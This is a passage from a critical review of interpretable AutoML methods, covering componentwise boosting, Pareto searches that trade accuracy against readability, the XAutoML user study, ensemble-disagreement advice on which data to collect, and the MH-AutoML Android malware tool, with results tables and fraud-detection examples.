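4. When the loss on held-out payments fails to improve twice in a row, it moves on to pairs of features, and after that to deep trees.

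The trees fit only what the simpler parts have left unexplained. All the additions for one feature merge into a single curve, so extra rounds don't make the model harder to read. Trying every pair of features would take too long on datasets with many features, so the tool first trains a random forest of 500 trees, each two levels deep, and considers only the pairs that appear in it most often.

A sum like this avoids the problem that SHAP had with the $620 payment, where it split the effect of combining a new address with a high amount between the two features. Here the combination is a separate term, so an analyst who decides to disregard the new address can remove both terms that involve it and get the correct score of 0.10. (The real tool adds up log-odds and gives as much credit as it can to single features, so its figures would look different.)

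The tool also reports how much each stage reduced the loss. On census data about who earned over $50,000 a year, single features accounted for 53.6 percent of the reduction, pairs for 28.6 percent and deep trees for 17.9 percent. Coors and colleagues warn that the plots can mislead if the trees contribute a lot. Users can switch the trees off, which lowered AUROC by at most 0.004 on the census data.

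To measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy, they ran the tool on 29 general datasets and compared its accuracy with published results for unrestricted tools. The averages below cover the 18 datasets with two classes.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| H2O AutoML | 0.885 |
| Auto-sklearn | 0.883 |
| Random forest with default settings | 0.874 |
| Componentwise boosting with deep trees | 0.845 |
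| Regularised logistic regression | 0.844 |
| Componentwise boosting without deep trees | 0.841 |

Coors and colleagues call their tool very competitive on most tasks, which seems overstated. Without deep trees, it came within one point of H2O on only two of the 18 datasets and did worse than H2O on all 11 datasets with more than two classes. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler readable model, beat it on 12 of the 18. The curves did help on some data, such as a dataset of speech sounds on which the tool scored 0.906 and logistic regression 0.813.

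Readability explains little of the gap of about four points, because the version with unreadable trees was almost as far behind. The implementation was probably part of the problem. Turning off the automatic tuning improved the readable version on 13 of the 18 datasets, and Coors and colleagues acknowledge that the tuning could be better.

Their results also fill a gap in Freitas's accuracy comparison, in which Auto-WEKA never chose a readable model for the German credit data. On that dataset, logistic regression, which people can read as a weighted sum, scored 0.786. That was only 0.01 below the best model, a tuned random forest at 0.796, while H2O scored 0.789.

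### Making readability a goal of the search

A tool can also search for accurate and readable models at the same time, and let the user choose between them. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, measure readability with three counts, where lower is better:

- the number of features that the model uses
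- the number of pairs of features that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other
- the number of features with a non-monotone effect, meaning that raising the feature sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it.

Usually, no single model is best on accuracy and all three counts, so the search looks for a Pareto front, which is the set of models that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

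Schneider and colleagues give an example that uses 72 weather features to predict days of high ozone. The table shows six of the 16 models their search returned, along with an ordinary XGBoost model. They published the counts as proportions, which the table converts to whole numbers.

| Model | AUROC | Features | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
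| B | 0.863 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| C | 0.872 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| D | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.895 | 32 | 0 | 25 |
| F | 0.906 | 31 | 378 | 31 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |

Model C dominates B because it is more accurate and uses fewer features and interactions. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because D is better on three measures but has one non-monotone feature, while C has none. Someone who needs every feature's effect to run in one direction would choose C. Most others would probably prefer D, which scores 3.7 AUROC points lower than XGBoost but uses five features instead of 72.

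B should not be on the front. The search picked its models by their cross-validation results, but the AUROCs in the table come from separate test data, on which B did worse than expected. Three more of the 16 models were dominated on the test data. A team using such a tool should therefore compare the models again on new cases before choosing one.

The search sorts features into groups. The model may not use the features in one group, and features in any other group may interact only with features in the same group. XGBoost can train under these limits. The search keeps 100 candidates, creates new ones by combining the groupings of two existing candidates and moving some features between groups at random, and discards the worst.

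Schneider and colleagues tested the method on 20 datasets, including one on spam email, and ran it ten times on each. On average, the search found a model that dominated the ordinary XGBoost model in 40 percent of runs, an untuned random forest in 81 percent, the Explainable Boosting Machine in 46 percent and a regularised linear model in 30 percent.

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers counted. They treated every feature of an ordinary XGBoost model as non-monotone because its training does not guarantee that a feature's effect runs in one direction, though some effects may well do so.

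### Whether the counts match what analysts can read

Schneider and colleagues concede that a model with low counts can still be complex. They did not ask anyone to read the models, so only argument supports the link between the counts and readability.

The argument is strongest for interactions. If no features interact, even an ensemble of 500 trees reduces to one curve per feature, and five small charts can show all of model D. SHAP values are also safer to use because there are no joint effects to divide among features.

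The count of interacting pairs can overstate the number of real interactions. If the address interacts with the amount and the amount with the hour, the method also counts the address and the hour as a pair. A group of 28 linked features would produce exactly the 378 pairs counted for Model F, but as few as 27 real interactions could link those features.

Non-monotone effects can be easy to understand. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before making a large one, so a fraud analyst would probably expect the risk to be high for very small and very large amounts and lower in between. A search that penalises non-monotone effects could replace this curve with a less accurate one that the analyst finds odd.

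A more serious weakness of counting features is that it ignores what each feature means. "Orders from this card in the last hour" counts as one feature, and so does the average product of three consecutive intervals. A tool that also engineers features could lower its count by combining several simple measurements into one obscure statistic. Bosch's survey suggests that this would make the model harder to understand.

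Analysts could test the counts by trying to predict the verdicts of models such as C, D and E. If they predicted the verdicts of low-count models no better than those of high-count ones, the tool would need a different measure. That change would be fairly easy to make in an existing system. For example, Barzegar and colleagues' tool for intrusion detection already searches for models that meet several goals at once, though readability isn't one of them.

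### Explaining the search and the finished model

Some tools don't change the AutoML search but explain its results. In *XAutoML*, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) first asked 36 people what they would need to know to trust AutoML. The participants worked in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and finance, but security was not among the fields listed. They ranked 24 cards, each with one piece of information. The table gives the average ranks of five cards, where 1 is most important.

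| Information | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Background on what the features mean | 7.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Explanations of single predictions | 9.5 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| A simplified version of the whole model | 11.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| How the tool chose the hyperparameters | 17.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 |

Domain experts, the group closest to fraud or malware analysts, cared much more about what the features meant than about how the tool had tuned the model. Their answers fit Lindauer and colleagues' expectation that such users mainly want to understand the final model.

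Zöller and colleagues then built XAutoML, which displays the results of several AutoML libraries, including auto-sklearn and FLAML. It lists all the models the search tried. For each one, the user can see performance measures, feature importance and LIME explanations of single cases. The tool also fits a decision tree that imitates the model. A slider sets the number of leaves, and a bar shows how closely the tree matches the model, so the user can see how much accuracy the explanation loses when the tree is simpler. Other screens replay the search step by step.

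The same 36 people tested the finished tool. They first looked at a notebook with auto-sklearn's usual output: a text description of the best model, its test result and a chart of the search's progress. They rated their agreement with five statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Then they used XAutoML to answer at least 16 questions, such as which features were important, and rated the statements again. The table covers four of the five statements.

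| Statement | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| They understood what the model did | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| They had enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| They had an idea of what happened in the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| They would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

These increases were all statistically significant, but they are hard to attribute to XAutoML's design. Everyone saw the notebook first, one of the researchers conducted each session, and the notebook had almost no charts. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that simpler charts might have worked as well. The ratings also concern how people felt about the models, and the fraud analysts felt better informed by explanations that did not improve their decisions. Participants answered 96 percent of the questions correctly, but they could read most of those answers directly off the screen.

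Of the 36 participants, 27 said they had machine-learning expertise. Zöller and colleagues do not report separate ratings for the other nine, and their figures for domain experts include people who also knew machine learning. They say that participants with little or no knowledge of machine learning learned only a little about the search, and that some weren't interested in it.

Non-specialists were also overconfident at first. After seeing only the notebook, people with less machine-learning expertise tended to claim a better understanding of what the model did (the correlation between expertise and claimed understanding was −0.33). When the interviewer asked them about the model, they repeated its purpose, and they remained convinced they understood it even when challenged. A security team without a specialist could easily make the same mistake, assuming they understand how a detector works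 because it is called "fraud model".

XAutoML seems to have made domain experts more critical. Most of them quickly rejected the model that the AutoML tool recommended, after looking at the imitation tree and the performance measures. This result is more useful than the ratings because it concerns a decision. Zöller and colleagues take it as a sign that domain experts can identify invalid models, but do not report whether the models the experts chose instead did better on new cases.

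Many participants felt overwhelmed by the amount of information the tool showed, usually for about the first 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for a manager who picks a model once a year. It would matter more for an analyst with a queue of payments, although an analyst would need only a few of the screens.

### Telling users what data to collect

Understanding a poor model does not improve it. Arzani and colleagues therefore try to give non-specialists something to act on, namely advice about which new examples to collect. Their method uses the fact that many AutoML tools produce an ensemble. Where the models in the ensemble disagree about a feature's effect, the training data probably contains too few examples. The method has four steps:

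1. It divides the range of each feature into intervals.
2. For each model, it calculates how much the prediction changes on average across each interval, and adds up these changes to draw a curve of the feature's effect.
3. It calculates the standard deviation of the models' curves in each interval.
4. It shows the user the average curve with error bars, and recommends collecting data wherever the standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

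Suppose the shop's ensemble has three models. For orders of around $100, their curves have values of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.008. For orders over $2,000, the values are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, and the standard deviation is 0.245. With a threshold of 0.02, the method would recommend labelling more orders over $2,000, which a fraud team could do without knowing anything about the three models.

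A more thorough version runs the AutoML tool ten times and compares the ten resulting ensembles. Arzani and colleagues tested both versions on two networking problems: predicting when an application should use Scream, a protocol that controls how fast it sends data, and classifying firewall records. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, shown as a range if they ran the method twice with different amounts of new data.

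| Source of extra training data | Scream | Firewall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 91.0% |
| Disagreement within one ensemble | 71.2% | 90.7% |
| Disagreement across ten runs | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Cases on which the models' verdicts differ | 68.9% | 92.0–93.4% |
| Cases with the least confident verdicts | 67.1% | 92.4–93.1% |
| Upsampling the rarer class | 76.7% | – |

The abstract reports a gain of 7 to 8 percent, but none of the results matches it. On the Scream data, the two gains are 6.3 percentage points (9.2 percent of the original accuracy) and 2.5 points. On the firewall data, the best version gained 0.7 points, and both standard methods for choosing new examples had higher averages.

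One class in the Scream data was much rarer than the other, which a machine-learning specialist would probably have noticed. Upsampling, which gives the rarer class more weight by adding copies or artificial variations of its examples, did best on this data and required no new measurements. A non-specialist who followed the advice on where to collect data would have gathered 280 new examples and still ended up with a slightly less accurate model. For this problem, an AutoML tool that checked for class imbalance would help more than one that explained where to collect data.

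In the firewall example, the models disagreed about low source ports (the port numbers on the sender's side) and about destination ports 443 to 445. A network expert knows that the sender's operating system usually assigns the source port, so it carries little information and some disagreement is normal. The expert also knows that port 443 is used for encrypted web traffic and is a common target of attacks that flood a server with requests. Arzani and colleagues suggest that the expert would ignore the recommendation about source ports and collect more data for the destination ports.

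That is a sensible use of expertise, but the researchers supplied the reasoning themselves. They did not give the charts to a network analyst or measure how much the expert's choice would improve the model. The range is also a little odd because it groups web traffic with port 445, which is for Windows file sharing. These unrelated services appear together only because the method treats port numbers as quantities.

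Disagreement between models is an imperfect warning, because models can agree and all be wrong. If every model in an ensemble had learned the recording dates in the ransomware data, their timestamp curves would look much the same, and the method would produce no recommendations.

### A tool for Android malware

The general tools above leave the security knowledge to the user. Assolin, Feitosa and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, present MH-AutoML, an AutoML tool specifically for detecting Android malware. Its pipeline has these stages:

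1. It describes the dataset and the computer, including missing values and the balance between malicious and harmless apps.
2. It cleans the data by removing duplicates and outliers and dealing with missing values.
3. It reduces the number of features, either by selecting some of them or by combining them through principal component analysis.
4. It tunes several models with the aim of catching as much malware as possible, and combines their votes.
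5. It explains the result with SHAP, LIME and feature importance, and keeps a record of every experiment.

Despite the paper's title, the final model is not inherently readable. It combines gradient boosting, random forests, randomised trees and a single decision tree. An analyst can read the decision tree, but it doesn't explain the other models' predictions. The analyst therefore depends on post-hoc explanations, as with most AutoML tools. Principal component analysis could make even those explanations hard to use, because it replaces features a malware analyst understands, such as "asks for permission to read text messages", with weighted sums of many features.

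Assolin and colleagues compared MH-AutoML with auto-sklearn, AutoGluon, TPOT, HyperGBM, Auto-PyTorch, LightAutoML and MLJAR on nine Android datasets. MH-AutoML had the highest recall (the share of malware caught) on six of the nine, including Drebin, where it caught 98.5 percent.

Recall favours a tool that tunes its models for recall, and a detector that flagged every app would score 100 percent. On one dataset, HyperGBM caught 96.8 percent of the malware, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which also accounts for false alarms, was only 0.13. An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. LightAutoML had the most consistent MCC across the datasets. On a balanced version of the largest dataset, it slightly outperformed MH-AutoML in both recall (96.4 percent against 95.7) and MCC (0.80 against 0.78). It also finished in 27 minutes, while MH-AutoML took 96 minutes.

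To compare transparency, Assolin and colleagues devised 20 questions in five categories. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and they convert the total for each category to a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores of four of the eight tools:

| Category | Questions | MH-AutoML | MLJAR | AutoGluon | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the pipeline's steps | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
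| Reporting of data and results | 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60–70 |
| Information on models, settings and logs | 4 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 58 | 58 | 42 | 8 |
| Display of the model's structure | 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

They conclude that MH-AutoML is superior in explainability, but it only ties with MLJAR in the interpretability category. The overall ranking depends on whether the five categories or the 20 questions count equally. MLJAR leads 86.7 to 81.7 on the category average, while MH-AutoML leads 34 to 33 on total points.

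Assolin and colleagues wrote the questions and mention no outside raters, so they presumably scored all eight tools themselves, including their own. They also report no test in which malware analysts read the explanations or used them to judge an app.

The questions mostly concern which functions a tool offers, such as SHAP or a readable type of model, and do not measure whether anyone can read the model it produces. TPOT earned only 8 out of 100 for interpretability, yet it chose most of the readable models in Saad and colleagues' benchmark. An analyst might well prefer a small tree from TPOT to a SHAP chart of MH-AutoML's combined vote.

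Data cleaning is a less prominent part of the tool but may help analysts more. In *MH-AutoML*, a master's thesis on the project, Assolin (2025) describes how an earlier version and similar tools failed on one Android dataset because they tried to treat text as numbers. The text included cryptographic hashes, which identify individual apps. MH-AutoML recognises the hashes, uses them to remove duplicate apps, and drops irrelevant columns such as the app's name and the marketplace it came from.

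This kind of cleaning prevents some misleading explanations. If most of the malware in a dataset came from one marketplace, a general tool might learn to recognise that marketplace, much as AutoGluon learned the recording dates of the ransomware. If a tool drops the marketplace column, an analyst doesn't have to notice the shortcut in an explanation, but the tool's developers must know which columns to drop.
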